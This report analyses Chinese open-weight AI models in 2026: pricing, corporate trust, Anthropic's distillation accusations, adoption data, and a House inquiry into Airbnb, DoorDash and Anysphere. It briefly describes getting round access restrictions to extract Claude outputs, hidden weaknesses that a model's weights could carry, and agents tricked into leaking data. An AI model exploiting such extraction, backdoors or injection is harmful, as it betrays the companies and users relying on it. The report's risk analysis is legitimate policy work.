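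This reading fits the summer's best Chinese models less well. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, at least four times what Alibaba had charged for Qwen3.5. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, reports that Kimi K3 cost 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol to run through Artificial Analysis's tests, but produced text at less than half the speed.

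### Whether American companies would trust it

The Decoder noted, as many enthusiastic reports did not, that Chinese AI companies had not yet broken into the US corporate market, although cost-conscious start-ups were reportedly trying their models. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, made a similar point in June. He told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that businesses worried about cost could choose Chinese models, but that companies, especially American ones, did not yet trust them.

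Taboga explains that to trust a supplier, a bank or hospital needs to know where its data goes and to have a contract it can enforce in court, neither of which comes with a file of weights. Chinese suppliers raise a further problem because China's laws oblige companies to cooperate with state intelligence. This worry mostly concerns hosted services, although a company that runs the weights itself still has to check them for faults.

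Suspicion has deterred start-ups less than Rolfes's remark suggests. Taboga cites a July CNBC report that Lindy, a US start-up, had moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and was saving millions of dollars. One company proves little about the market, but the case shows that large savings can outweigh distrust. Banks, hospitals and public bodies have less freedom to make that choice.

### The accusations of copying

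Distillation now usually means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In the original method, the "student" model learns to match the probability that the "teacher" gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to models don't reveal those probabilities, so an outsider can copy only the text. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. Anthropic's terms of service forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and the company does not offer Claude in China.

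Anthropic published its first detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a week after Alibaba released Qwen3.5. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, but did not name Alibaba. Anthropic named Alibaba in June, in a letter to two senators that Freifeld (2026) reported on for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

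The last column of the table applies an assumption that Lambert made in February, that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

| Accused developer | Accusation (2026) | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
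| Alibaba | June | Over 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |

Anthropic said it had identified the three companies from internet addresses, payment patterns, request metadata, and tips from other firms that had seen the same activity. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the records behind these claims, so outsiders cannot check them. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3, according to Taboga.

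According to Just Security, a law and policy website, OpenAI told the House committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Just Security concluded that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". In April the White House accused China of taking US companies' AI work on an industrial scale.

Anthropic dates the Alibaba campaign to between 22 April and 5 June. It began nine weeks after the release of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, so it cannot have contributed to that model. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, could more plausibly have benefited. Alibaba could still have used distillation to train Qwen3.5, either from other companies' models or from Anthropic's without being detected. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

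Anthropic also had an interest in how people understood its findings. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and the success of Chinese models is an obvious argument that those limits do not work. The company replied that the progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Establishing this would take evidence of how much the copied text improved the models, which a count of exchanges does not provide.

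### How much distillation helps

Lambert's view of distillation changed during the year. On 17 February he thought constant distillation probably explained a large part of how open models kept up, though he expected it to matter less in future. A week later, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he wrote that it was not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' later-stage training. By July he thought any contribution it made to Kimi K3 was relatively small.

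He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were only enough for an experiment, but that the Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve a model. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens of worked examples at the comparable stage, a small fraction of MiniMax's implied total. Using the text well is difficult. Researchers have often found that a student model gets worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs. Lambert and Brand say in *Open models recap* that the best public set of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model. Attempts to improve on it with stronger teachers have failed for unknown reasons.

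Lambert's main argument is that a stronger model can supply the worked examples a model first learns to imitate, but the model must generate its own attempts at tasks during the reinforcement learning that follows. Another model's attempts would not provide feedback on its own behavior. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning.

Taboga gives a statistical reason why imitation alone works badly on long tasks. Suppose the student has a small chance ε of departing from what the teacher would do at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is

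1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

With ε at 1%, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. After a departure, the student may face a situation that the teacher's examples don't cover, which makes further mistakes more likely. A model trained on its own attempts has had practice at recovering. The formula probably overstates the problem, since a departure need not be an error and a teacher's examples can include corrections of its own mistakes.

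Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued instead that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a strong model can grade a weaker one's attempts. Lambert and Brand replied that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that having the best US models grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow. They also doubted this grading would work better than a grader the developer had trained for the purpose.

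Anthropic's findings give Thompson some support. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, the use he described, although 150,000 exchanges would cover only a tiny part of a large run. If Anthropic counted correctly, Alibaba-affiliated operators got 28.8 million exchanges out of Claude in 45 days, about as many as the attempts in a large run, which makes cost and speed look like weaker objections. Reuters did not report what they used the exchanges for. A stronger model can also contribute a lot to reinforcement learning by writing the practice tasks.

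Others have also played down the effect of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) considers it a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to US models would hurt independent companies most and large technology firms least, because the large firms have so much data of their own. That is plausible for Alibaba, yet the largest distillation campaign Anthropic alleged was Alibaba's.

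US developers also copy from Chinese models. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the US company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of fine-tuning its model Inkling. This was legal because Moonshot had published the weights. As open models improve, Chinese developers can also learn from one another's models and need Claude or GPT less.

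The best test would be to train the same model twice, once on Claude's outputs and once on those of an older open model, and compare the results. Brand doubts that any company will publish such a comparison, because it would have to reveal how it obtained the data. For now, the most defensible view is Brand and Lambert's conclusion that distillation can save a few months in a particular skill but cannot produce a leading model by itself. If it could, any developer could catch up with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs, but few have come close.

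### Following with a tenth of the computing power

Epoch AI asked how companies could keep up with rivals that have ten times as much computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The poorer companies can invent better methods, copy their rivals' methods or train on the outputs of their rivals' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer companies more than the richer ones.

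Epoch AI doubts that Chinese labs keep up through their own inventions, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computing and OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important ones. Copying can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, seven months after its release and with few details to go on. But the copier still needs months to train a model, and the leader keeps advancing in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs.

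Training on the output of rivals' models helps companies that are behind the most. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it lets a company reach the same performance with several times less computing, though not ten times less. The gain varies by skill. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 came close to R1 on a mathematics test (92.8% versus 97.3%) but fell well short on graduate-level science questions (49.1% versus 71.5%).

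Lambert suggested two further explanations in February. One is that Chinese developers build openly on each other's work. GLM-5, for example, uses two of DeepSeek's attention methods, one of which cuts the computing needed for long texts by a third to a half. Sharing saves Chinese companies from solving the same problem several times. But American companies can read the same papers, so sharing better explains why Chinese developers keep up with one another than why they keep up with American developers.

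The other explanation is that extra computing brings smaller and smaller returns. If a model's score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in computing, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing will always be the same number of points behind. The lag in years is then

L = log R / log g

where R is how many times more computing the leader has, and g is how many times the leader's computing grows each year. Suppose, for illustration, that both are ten. The follower is then exactly one year behind. If distillation makes its computing go three times as far, R falls to 3.3 and the lag to just over six months. The two explanations therefore work together, and the lag stays the same as long as both companies keep growing at the same rate. Epoch AI tentatively explains the record in a similar way: the gap in ability has changed little because the gap in computing has changed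 little.

In April, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and China's difficulty making chips. Kimi K3 soon made that forecast look too pessimistic about China's progress, at least for a few months. Lambert and Brand suggested several reasons. Following known methods takes fewer resources than finding new ones. Chinese companies had fewer customers to serve, which left more of their chips free for training. They had probably also gained chips through smuggling, data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and growing production at home.

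It is less clear how far this applies to Alibaba. Epoch AI's tenfold comparison covers two start-ups, whereas Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can use its own data centres. Lambert and Brand think Alibaba's problem is focus. Its small models are excellent, but its largest ones have ranked lower against their competitors, perhaps because its cloud business gains so much from developers who get used to the small ones.

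### What share prices showed

Alibaba's shares barely moved on the release, rising 1.14% to $157.50 before the US market opened on Tuesday 17 February, the first trading day after the announcement, according to a Benzinga report carried by Webull. The rise is hard to interpret because some of it may have been a recovery from the previous session, on Friday 13 February, when the Pentagon published and withdrew its list shortly before the close. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026) reported that the list "roiled" the shares of the companies on it.

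Zhipu AI's shares moved far more that month, rising over 40% in one day shortly after the company released GLM-5 and raised the price of its programming subscription by 30%. Zhipu AI depends on its models, while Alibaba earns most of its money elsewhere. HSBC analyst Charlene Liu, whom the Benzinga report also cites, based her favourable view of Alibaba on demand for its cloud services.

In a study published in October, Taboga finds the same contrast after a larger shock. The study compares price changes around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, measured from the first day's close to the last day's close in each period.

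| Share or index | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

The US market fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, which suggested to investors that the world would need fewer AI chips. Moonshot made no such claim for Kimi K3 and did not price it as a cheap substitute, though it charged only about half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga's interpretation is that investors saw Moonshot as one more supplier of an expensive product, which was worst for companies that sold little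 besides similar products.

Alibaba lost hardly anything. Taboga argues that this is because customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. They also pay for software, search, fast and reliable computing, and a contract, all of which Alibaba can supply. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand.

Taboga warns against treating the price changes as effects of the two releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also reassessing chip shares while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga does not try to separate these influences, and the choice of dates is partly a matter of judgement. The most important gap in the comparison is that MiniMax and Zhipu AI had no listed shares in January 2025, so nobody knows whether DeepSeek R1 would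 have hurt them as much.

Investors had no settled view of what copying would do to the American companies either. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it accused Alibaba in June. Jay Ritter, an expert on initial public offerings, told Osmonbekov that the dispute might make Anthropic look strategically important, but that doubts about its future profits would probably matter more. Rolfes was less worried, comparing Claude to a new car and its imitators to used cars, which many buyers would pass over even at a lower price.

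## Who uses Qwen and other Chinese open-weight models

No one, including Alibaba, has a full list of Qwen's users, so researchers count what is public: downloads, the modified versions that people publish, and the models that scientists name in their papers. In 2026 a congressional inquiry added details from inside three American companies.

### Downloads and derivative models

Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026 up to its August report on open models, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. The Qwen figure appears in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article republished by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body.

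News reports that week led with a larger number, 3 billion. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) describes it as the total for the previous six months, but CCPIT describes it as Qwen's cumulative total on all platforms, including China's ModelScope. CCPIT's description fits the other evidence better. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 942 million Qwen downloads on Hugging Face by March 2026. Adding Hugging Face's own count for 2026, with the overlapping months counted only once, gives somewhat less than 3 billion, and downloads on other platforms could easily make up the difference. The fair figure to compare with Google's and Meta's totals is therefore 2.045 billion, which is about five times Google's and nine times Meta's.

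Alibaba also told Fortune that developers had made more than 300,000 derivative models from Qwen by training it further, compressing it or otherwise altering it. Hugging Face found 151,448 on its own site, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. Alibaba may be including models on other platforms or using a looser definition. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as finding 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. The steady rate suggests that people were not just trying out each new release.

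Lambert and Brand track a narrower set of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and other specialised models, and assign each model to the region where its developer is headquartered. The table shows cumulative downloads.

| Developer's home | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
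| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

By this measure, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, and Qwen accounts for 82% of the Chinese total. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads but still attribute a spike in June 2024 mostly to spam.

Hugging Face's spring report shows a smaller Chinese lead. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, the report put the Chinese share of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026 at 41%, and the American share at 36.5%. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models received about 62% of the downloads added over nearly the same year, probably because Lambert and Brand exclude many small specialised models and count only three regions. China leads in both counts, but the size of its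 lead depends heavily on which models are included.

### Why downloads are a poor count of users

Hugging Face counts a download each time a program requests a model's files. A software team that automatically tests its product several times a day may fetch the same small model for every test and add hundreds of downloads a month. A company that copies a model to its own servers once and uses it to answer millions of customers may add only one. Cloud providers also keep their own copies. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls downloads "a very noisy metric", though still the best one available.

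Download counts can be erratic. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads 90 days after its release, which was poor for a model of its size, but 16 million by 23 May 2026. Automated downloading could explain such a jump more easily than a sudden increase in new users.

A change in method adds to the uncertainty about the size of China's lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal daily spikes from the data up to July 2025, but not from the monthly downloads they added from August 2025 onward. China's lead over the United States grew from 23 million to 428 million in the unfiltered period, so automated traffic may have contributed more to that growth than to the earlier figures. It is more certain that China leads, because it is also ahead in derivative models and in traffic on OpenRouter.

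Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads that Lambert and Brand track. The most downloaded model in their May list, the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, had 206.8 million downloads. In February, six small Qwen3 models together had about as many downloads as all the models from Mistral, MiniMax, Moonshot, Nvidia, OpenAI and Zhipu AI. The popularity of such small models has little to do with whether China can match the best American models.

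### The largest models

Qwen leads among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with 44% of downloads, but does much worse among those with more than 250 billion, where DeepSeek has 47%. Interconnects attributes DeepSeek's success mainly to four models, two versions each of V3 and R1. The large models matter commercially because American start-ups that want to train a very capable model of their own often begin with a large Chinese one.

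OpenRouter's figures also favour other Chinese developers. In January 2026 Chinese models processed 72.7% of the open-model tokens there, according to Lambert and Brand. DeepSeek had 31.1% and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%. Xiaomi's share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, which it had released only the month before and which hardly appears in the download figures. These shares cover only the ten most used open models each month, so they understate developers whose traffic is spread over many models, as Qwen's may be.

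Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did better than this history would suggest. To compare it with others of its size, Lambert and Brand use their Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of times people or programs have downloaded model m within t days of its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among models in the same size group, b. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of that tenth-place count. Comparing models at the same age keeps older ones from scoring higher merely because they have been available longer.

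| Model | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | RAM after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 10.4 million | 9.55 |
| GLM-5 | 362,000 | 4.4 million | 8.1 million | 7.43 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 258,000 | 2.2 million | 6.4 million | 5.85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25,000 | 114,000 | 648,000 | 0.59 |

The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was a success for such a large model, but it came third among the three big Chinese releases of early 2026. It also ranked behind the same two models on Artificial Analysis's index in February. The much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had 12.7 million downloads after 60 days, three times as many as the larger model had at that age.

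The 6.4 million figure combines several official formats of the model. The main version had 3.8 million downloads as of 23 May, which ranked it tenth in its size group for total downloads. Few of the 6.4 million downloads can have been complete copies, because a full copy is 807 gigabytes and Hugging Face would have had to send more than five million terabytes in three months for this one model. Many requests were probably for single files, compressed versions or parts of the model that a user already had.

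### Use in scientific papers

Scientific papers are better evidence of real use, because authors usually name the models they used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21.34 million full-text articles in S2ORC, an open research collection, for the names of language models. The study covers the whole collection up to June 2026 rather than a sample, but it excludes papers whose full text S2ORC doesn't hold.

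Searching for model names also turns up irrelevant papers, because "Gemini" and "Falcon" have other meanings and authors often mention models they did not use. Dunivin therefore trained one program to check that an ambiguous name referred to a language model, and another to check that the authors had used the model. A third removed statements in which authors disclosed that ChatGPT had helped with their writing or literature search. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 onwards.

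DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, labelled the 1,500 passages used to train each of the first two programs. Its labels closely matched human ones on small test sets. In cross-validation, the program that detected use matched DeepSeek's labels 89% of the time. A paper counts as using a model if one of its passages passes the checks, so papers that discuss a model repeatedly are more likely to be counted by mistake.

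Dunivin separates papers that use one family of models from those that use several. A paper that uses one family usually uses a model to study something else, and its authors had to choose which family to use. A paper that uses several often compares them, so its authors may include Qwen because readers expect to see it. The table gives the share of papers in each group that used each family in the first half of 2026.

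| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |

In 2023, 80.9% of papers that used only one model family used GPT. By 2026, Qwen ranked second, well ahead of the third-place family, and the share for all open-weight models had reached 44.0%. Chinese families made up 60.5% of that open-weight use.

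Much of this demand came from China. After adjusting for publication date and research field, Dunivin estimates that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. For example, that would raise an otherwise similar researcher's chance from 40% to about 60%. An adjusted 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the adjusted shares were 15.0% and 18.5%, respectively.

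Dunivin concludes that scientists are not turning to open models in general for the sake of open science. Access is probably part of the explanation, since Anthropic, for example, does not offer Claude in China. The 9.2% shows that people outside China also use Chinese open models, though far fewer than the overall download figures might suggest.

### Three American companies

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The remark helped prompt an inquiry by two US House committees. On 29 April 2026 their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *House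 committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the chairmen asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what contact they had had with the developers.

The chairmen wrote to the delivery company DoorDash on 31 July. Their letter cited an X post in which co-founder Andy Fang described the company's use of Chinese models, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026). All three companies had therefore attracted attention before the committees contacted them. They are useful examples, but they don't show how many American companies use Chinese models.

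All three companies gave the committees documents and briefed their staff. The committees also read written answers and internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, held closed meetings with agencies and academics, and consulted American AI developers, who compete with Chinese ones. Outsiders cannot check the classified material. The facts about the companies are the most reliable part of the evidence because they come mostly from the companies.

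#### Airbnb

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has said publicly that it prefers Qwen to American models because it is "fast and cheap", a reason the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted in its April letter.

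A capability gap of several months may hardly matter for this kind of work. A model that summarises a quarter of a million calls a day has to be accurate enough, fast and inexpensive, but it doesn't need to solve research-level mathematics. Airbnb was already relying on Qwen months before Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February, so that release cannot explain why Airbnb first chose Qwen.

#### DoorDash

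DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the company had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. The total cost could have been as low as $125,000, so the count doesn't show how much of DoorDash's business depended on these models.

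DoorDash estimated that replacing one of these models, which it had embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could replace them in most of its other uses almost immediately. Some headlines and summaries gave the six-month figure without the second estimate.

#### Anysphere

Anysphere made Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, by further training a base model from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi. It sold the model under its own name, and the public learned of the Chinese base model only after an independent developer identified it.

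Companies that wanted to adapt a very large model had few American ones to choose from. In most months of 2026, the largest American open-weight models had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese ones had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion, according to Hugging Face figures in CCPIT. This difference in size may help explain why Anysphere chose Moonshot's model.

#### Free to use and hard to trace

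Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none. Alibaba therefore earned nothing directly from the hundreds of thousands of tasks its models perform for Airbnb each day. Any payment for the computing goes to the company that runs the servers. As IANS points out, corporate spending figures can therefore miss even very heavy use.

American companies can also access Chinese models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lets them deal only with an American supplier. Quartz (2026) notes that US law does not prohibit companies from using Chinese models, although some government agencies have banned models such as DeepSeek's.

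The chairmen recognised that companies were attracted by competitive performance, lower costs, more room for customisation and less reliance on a few sellers of closed models (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Their tone had been harsher in April, when Moolenaar said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices threatened "critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

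### The committees' findings and proposals

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the US economy, though much of that use was hard to track. They attributed the wide use to cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier, and found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

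The company evidence and the download data support both findings reasonably well, but they don't establish how widespread serious use is. The committees used Hugging Face's 41% share, which has the faults of any download count. In April the chairmen also cited an estimate that Chinese models' share of "global AI workloads" had risen from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. No one can measure that share directly, because companies that run models on their own servers don't have to report their use.

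The committees' other three findings were that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models came from distilling American ones, that Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent, and that the security risks are growing. They also criticised American firms for selling training data to Chinese developers. Bot Mutiny says the committees cited a Forbes report that put these sales at about $500 million a year, a figure they did not confirm themselves.

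According to the committees, the "monetization phase" of China's strategy has begun. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. But of the 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face examined, 59% had the Apache 2.0 licence and 22% had the similarly permissive MIT licence. None was limited to non-commercial use. A developer can choose stricter terms for its next model, but companies that already have a copy under Apache 2.0 can keep using it under that licence.

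The committees also examined Chinese military purchasing records. A July tender for a cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. Some American companies use the same model families. This overlap is weak evidence of danger to those companies, because armies and companies can both easily download public models. The isolated network also illustrates that a user can run such a model without any contact with its developer.

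The committees made 12 recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. They want the government to test Chinese models systematically and create a standard for recording where a model comes from. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list showing buyers which models a product contains. Composer 2 is a good argument for such a list, because Cursor's customers had no other way to know which model they were using.

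Under the strictest proposals, federal agencies could not run Chinese models on their systems, and contractors could not use them in government work, apart from a few exceptions granted by waiver. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions. Airbnb could apparently keep using Qwen for ordinary customer support, but a federal contractor would need to check its tools for Chinese models, including those built into American products such as Cursor. These proposals have no legal force unless Congress or the administration acts on them.

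### The comparison with Huawei

Moolenaar and Garbarino compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen argue that AI could be even harder to remove, because a company can copy a model, change it, rename it and build it into other products.

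The comparison describes how the technology spreads well. Airbnb's "fast and cheap" is much like the rural carriers' reason for choosing Huawei. The chairmen are also right that models are harder to find than equipment. An inspector can see a radio on a tower, but an outside developer had to investigate to uncover the origin of Composer 2.

The comparison with network equipment works less well for the risk of spying. Network equipment carries customers' communications and often needs updates from its manufacturer for years, while a downloaded model needs no contact with its developer. In April, Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could give Beijing the data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere. By November the committees had learned that Airbnb ran its models in the United States and had no agreement with a Chinese developer, and accepted that this arrangement substantially reduces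 the risk of sending data directly to China. The China technology expert Samm Sacks argues, according to Semafor, that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server.

Running a model on a company's own servers does not remove every risk. In 2025 Nathan Lambert wrote that people underestimated how many companies could not use Chinese models even this way, although their staff knew that weights alone cannot send data back to the developer. Willison (2025) explains that because the developers keep their training data secret, no one can rule out that a model adds hidden weaknesses to the code it writes. That worry applies more to Cursor, whose users put the model's code into their own products, than to a system that summarises Airbnb's calls.

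Replacing a model is also easier than replacing a network. A company has to choose another model, adapt it to its data and test the results, but it doesn't have to send crews to thousands of sites. The chairmen warn that removal would take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash's answers suggest a much smaller burden, with six months for its hardest case and almost no delay for most others. The total burden could still be large if thousands of companies first had to find out which of their suppliers' products contained a Chinese model.

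Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen that a customer has already downloaded, so users depend on the company mainly for new versions. It kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private in November 2026, and customers who stay with an older model will gradually fall behind, though they can run another developer's open model on the same servers. Users of closed American models also risk losing access to the model they already use. Fortune mentions a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on overseas access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A foreign company that held a model's weights would not have lost access in that way.

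The Huawei precedent already influences American policy. According to Lawfare, seven senators cited the Huawei replacement programme when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, and a December 2025 defence budget bill required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Lawfare doubts that Washington has learned the right lesson from the Huawei case.

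### Replies to the inquiry

None of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment on the committees' report, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The public therefore knows their side mainly from executives' earlier remarks and what the committees chose to publish.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supported the chairmen. He told Smalley that companies driven by costs "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues". Airbnb and DoorDash only partly fit that description. Airbnb kept its models on American servers, and DoorDash had a process for approving models, although neither fact shows how thoroughly the companies tested them.

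Earlier, when the committees wrote to DoorDash, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Chinese industry experts who called the request politically driven and warned that such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an interest in defending Chinese technology, but nearly 200 US start-ups also raised the issue of cost when they opposed broad restrictions that summer. They said that losing cheap models would make development more expensive and strengthen the large sellers of closed models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*.

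In late July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir backed a letter urging the government to preserve access to downloadable models. Several of them profit from open models regardless of where the models come from. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out servers. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban and favoured controls aimed at particular capabilities and risks of misuse.

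Just Security noted that the industry letter did not mention China. The site published an argument against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, which called for more evidence to guide government and industry decisions. The committees' proposal to test Chinese models systematically would supply some of that evidence. A bill of materials would also supply some, because companies need to know which model they are using before they can decide whether to trust it.

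## Security and censorship tests of Chinese open-weight models

People who distrust Chinese open-weight models often treat four separate concerns as one: the model might send data to China, its weights might contain biased or hidden behaviour, its safeguards might be weak, and its release might give dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them. A company that runs the model on its own servers keeps its data from the developer, but this does little about the other three concerns.

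| Worry | Who could suffer | Does running the model privately help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes to the developer in China | The company and its customers | Yes |
| The weights contain biased or hidden behaviour | The company and its customers | No, because the behaviour comes with the weights |
| Safeguards are weak | The company, or the victims of a malicious user | Partly, because the company can add its own filters and limits |
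| Anyone can use dangerous abilities | Whoever an attacker chooses | No, because attackers run their own copies |

Even on a private server, an agent with access to email or the web can still leak data if an outsider tricks it.

The main US and British government evaluations focused on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Their results do not apply to Qwen3.5, because each company trains its models differently. The closest result for an Alibaba model comes from a censorship test by CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, that included Qwen3-Next-80B. Alibaba released that model five months before Qwen3.5.

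### Agreement with Beijing's talking points

CAISI ran the test in November 2025 as part of its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot. It asked several models the same kinds of questions in Chinese, English, Spanish and Arabic, and calculated the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that each model's answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

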